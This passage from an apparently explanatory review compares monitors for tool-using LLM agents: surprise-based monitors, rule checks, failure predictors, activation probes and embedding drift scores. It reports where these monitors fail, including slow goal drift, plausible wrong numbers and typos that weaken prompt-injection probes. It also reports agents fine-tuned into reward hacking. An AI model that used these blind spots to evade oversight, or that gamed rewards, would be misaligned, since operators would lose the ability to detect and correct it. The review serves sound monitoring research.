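| Agent suddenly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of the five collections with this fault |
| Tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor was worst at detecting faults in what the agent read, because the agent often carried on as usual. Poisoned files could go undetected for the same reason. Adding features that compare tool results with the agent's requests raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. Even then, the monitor could not detect a wrong number that looked plausible.

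Every monitor based on step-by-step surprise missed slow changes of goal. The predictor works from the run so far, so once the agent begins to drift, its predictions partly shift with the agent's behaviour. Each new step then looks only slightly unusual and adds little to the running total of surprise.

The monitor also needs time to detect a fault. Dubey compared it with a simpler monitor that measures how far each step is from healthy steps and has no memory of the run. When three or fewer steps remained after the fault began, the main monitor's detection rate was only 9 points higher. With nine or more steps left, it was 40 points higher. In a collection of other researchers' runs, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the first error, and the main monitor detected 4.8% of all failures in the collection.

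A monitor fitted to one agent can fail on another. Dubey fitted one to Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on matching tasks. It flagged 75% of healthy runs and separated failures from successes barely better than chance. Refitting it on Llama raised its AUROC to 0.885.

Those alarms are false for an operator who wants to know whether a run is failing, but they would be correct if a provider had secretly replaced Qwen with Llama. The same monitor can therefore detect a changed agent, although Dubey did not test it for that purpose. Harmless changes can also increase its errors. At a high temperature, 36% of healthy runs set off an alarm even after Dubey had refitted the monitor to runs at that temperature.

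### Simple checks

These faults were mostly artificial. In 30 runs without artificial faults, Dubey found 11 natural failures. In seven of them, the agent stopped without giving an answer, which the monitors could not detect. A five-line program caught all seven, with no false alarms, by checking whether the last step was empty or just a tool call.

Dubey then wrote checks for tasks where the agent had to gather figures and report a total. One check recalculates the total from the results the agent received, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. The comparison below uses the same runs for both methods.

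| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor fitted to healthy runs | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculating the total | 60% | 0% |
| Recalculating the total and checking for required calls | 96% | 0% |

Dubey designed the checks after seeing failures in these runs, which could have made the checks look more effective than they were. But on 120 new runs, the two checks together still caught 93% of failures with no false alarms. Rerunning the flagged part of a task and telling the agent which check it had failed corrected 45% of the wrong runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

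These checks work because the correct total follows from the tool results. Tidying a folder has no correct answer to compute, but a few lines of code could still check whether the user had confirmed each deletion, which would measure the shared-drive agent's confirmation rate without a predictor. A learned monitor is more useful for behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule for.

A simple rule can also do little better than chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor that made an agent withhold its answer after a second tool error or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 600 tasks, the monitor cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly from 56% to 33%. But it withheld a third of the answers, and withholding the same number at random would have cut the share to 37%.

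Even this small advantage depended on poor scoring, because the reference texts described the tasks without giving the right answers. Gurram recalculated the correct results for 475 of the tasks. The monitor had withheld 186 answers, and the model got 100 of those tasks wrong in a separate run without the monitor. Since the model got 70% of all the tasks wrong, withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones.

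Some of this shortfall may be chance, since two runs of the same model with identical settings disagreed on about 15% of results. The rule about numbers also reacted to list numbering and parts of dates. Dubey's checks tested whether the answer was right, while Gurram's monitor relied on unreliable signs that it might be wrong. Stopping a third of an agent's tasks will prevent some failures however badly the alarm works, so the fair comparison is with stopping the same number at random.

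### Training on runs that failed

Huang and colleagues trained their monitor on both successful and failed runs. At each step, it estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps. The labels come from each run's outcome. If a 20-step run failed and H is 3, only steps 17 to 20 get the failure label. If H is unlimited, every step does.

The monitor reads the action, the tool and its arguments, and the result. A network with a running memory then updates the risk estimate. Huang and colleagues trained the monitor on 70% of the about 62,000 recorded runs in the four benchmarks and set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. The table gives the results for unlimited H.

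| Type of task | Failed runs detected | False alarms on successful runs | Average share of the run left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| Customer service | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| Tasks with written skills to follow | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| Command-line work | 88% | 11% | 62% |

In the last column, undetected failures count as 0%. Setting H to 3 raised detection in customer service to almost 100%, but on average only 17% of the run was then left.

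The comparison with other monitors suggests that labels help monitors warn earlier, but it does not isolate their effect. One monitor, trained only on successful runs, flagged every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with just 4–8% of the run left. Another had the same labels as PrefixGuard but saw only the name and status of each tool, and it also warned late. PrefixGuard had both the labels and the full record of each step, and no monitor in the comparison had the full record without the labels.

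More precise labels might help further. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) trains a monitor to recognise the first critical error that the agent does not correct. If a run fails, the steps before that error still count as sound, whereas PrefixGuard with unlimited H labels them all as failing.

An operator worried about tampering is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of it. A monitor fitted only to healthy runs doesn't need those examples, and can at least react to kinds of change that nobody has recorded.

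### A failing run or a hard task?

Studies of these monitors often report AUC (also called AUROC), which here measures how often a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, counting ties as half.

A monitor can have a high AUC without being able to tell when a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that always gives the first task a risk of 0.1 and the second a risk of 0.9 would have a high AUC across all twenty runs, even though it ignores what happens in each run.

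There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same task, so they tie and count as 9.
- In the remaining pair, the failure is on the easy task and the success on the hard one, so the predictor gets it wrong.

The AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, the same as guessing.

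In the larger collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.9% of the pairs of runs compared different tasks or different agents. A predictor using only how often each agent failed each task reached an AUC of up to 0.945. When they compared attempts at the same task by the same agent, monitors given the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Scores improved later in the run, but stopping runs early began to save compute only at an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

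PrefixGuard may have benefited from this effect, because every task in its test set also appeared in training. Huang and colleagues did not test it on new tasks or agents. On the shared drive, a monitor that recognises hard tasks would raise more alarms in a month of difficult work, even if the agent had not changed, and might miss a tampered run on an easy task.

### Probes on internal activity

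An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. (It is unrelated to a probe set.) The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activity by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The operator needs access to the model's weights, but may get a warning before the agent writes anything unusual.

*Goal-Drift Probes* tests this on an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agent works in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it finds and moves objects using text commands. The probes predicted three steps in advance whether a run would fail.

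| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.989 |
| Kinds of task left out of training | 0.99 on average |
| New runs with different random seeds | 0.88–0.91 |
| Separate set of ALFWorld tasks | 0.88–0.90 |
| Same method on Llama-3-8B | 0.97–0.98 |

After the researchers removed the step number's linear effect from the activity, the AUC was still at least 0.939. This check matters because the number of steps could have explained much of the main result. Matsnev found that it alone predicted failure very well in simulated household tasks.

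It is less clear how well the probes would work elsewhere. New random seeds alone lowered the AUC to about 0.9, and all the tests used the same simulated household. An agent working on a company's shared drive would encounter far more varied files, requests and tools. The probes could also be detecting signs of difficulty that household tasks share, and only comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would rule that out.

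Despite the paper's title, its probes predict failure, which the paper treats as a sign that the agent has lost track of its goal. A run in which the agent tidies every folder but stops asking before deleting would not count as a failure.

Probes have done worse at predicting harmful actions. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B that identified the subject of a prompt almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 points more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome. Probes trained on one subject gave no improvement on another in five of six cases.

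In another test, the researchers found a direction in the activity of a Qwen model that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original. But the reading along that direction never crossed its alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe response. Such a reading might help an operator detect that someone has altered the weights, but it would not show when the altered agent was about to do harm.

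Small changes in the input can affect probes too. *Latent Undertow* reports that about three common typos per message cut one probe's detection of prompt injection by 12 percentage points at a false alarm rate of 1%, though the typos did not substantively change the model's responses. Reading the activity at several points in the text reduced the loss to about 4 points. Moving the shared-drive agent to a team that types carelessly could therefore weaken the monitor even if the agent had not drifted.

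### Comparing text with descriptions of good and bad behaviour

Customers of closed models can't use activation probes, but they can analyse text. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, offers a monitor for coding agents that compares text with short descriptions of good and bad behaviour. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is

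drift score = similarity to good descriptions − similarity to bad descriptions

Each similarity is an average over the three closest descriptions, and a low score triggers a warning.

The wording of the descriptions mattered most. Wang first used general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", which gave an AUC of 0.51 on 100 invented prompts. Rewriting them as concrete first-person actions, such as checking a live website after an update, raised it to 0.79, and a better text model raised it to 0.84. Wang then added descriptions based on prompts the monitor had misclassified, which gave 0.92, but this figure is probably too high because it comes from the same 100 prompts. In the abstract, Wang also claims an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test lists the results as still to come.

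More basically, the monitor scores the user's prompt, not the agent's output. If someone tampered with the shared-drive agent and users kept making the same requests, the score would stay the same. The monitor can warn that a request resembles past trouble, but it cannot show that the agent has changed. The warnings also had little overall effect when Wang added them to prompts for six other models. A judge's average score for safe behaviour rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, which could be chance, although the models got better at refusing to invent past agreements.

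### Looking for a change across many runs

An operator could use one of these monitors to detect drift in the agent itself by recording the highest score in each run during a baseline period, then testing whether later runs score higher. The test would have to compare runs on similar tasks and use a monitor that reads the agent's steps or activity.

If someone has altered the weights, what the monitor can detect also depends on the agent's surroundings. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* describes agents that were fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and then did it in household and shopping tasks, especially where the environment gave them an easy way to gain points without doing the job. The researchers conclude that readings of the agent's internal activations are not enough on their own, and combine them with information about the choice the agent faces. The operator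 of the shared drive would likewise need to know which readings came from steps where the agent had something to delete.

These studies test monitors mostly on benchmarks and simulated tasks. They do not show what the large AI laboratories monitor in their own deployed agents, or whether any laboratory uses self-prediction errors.
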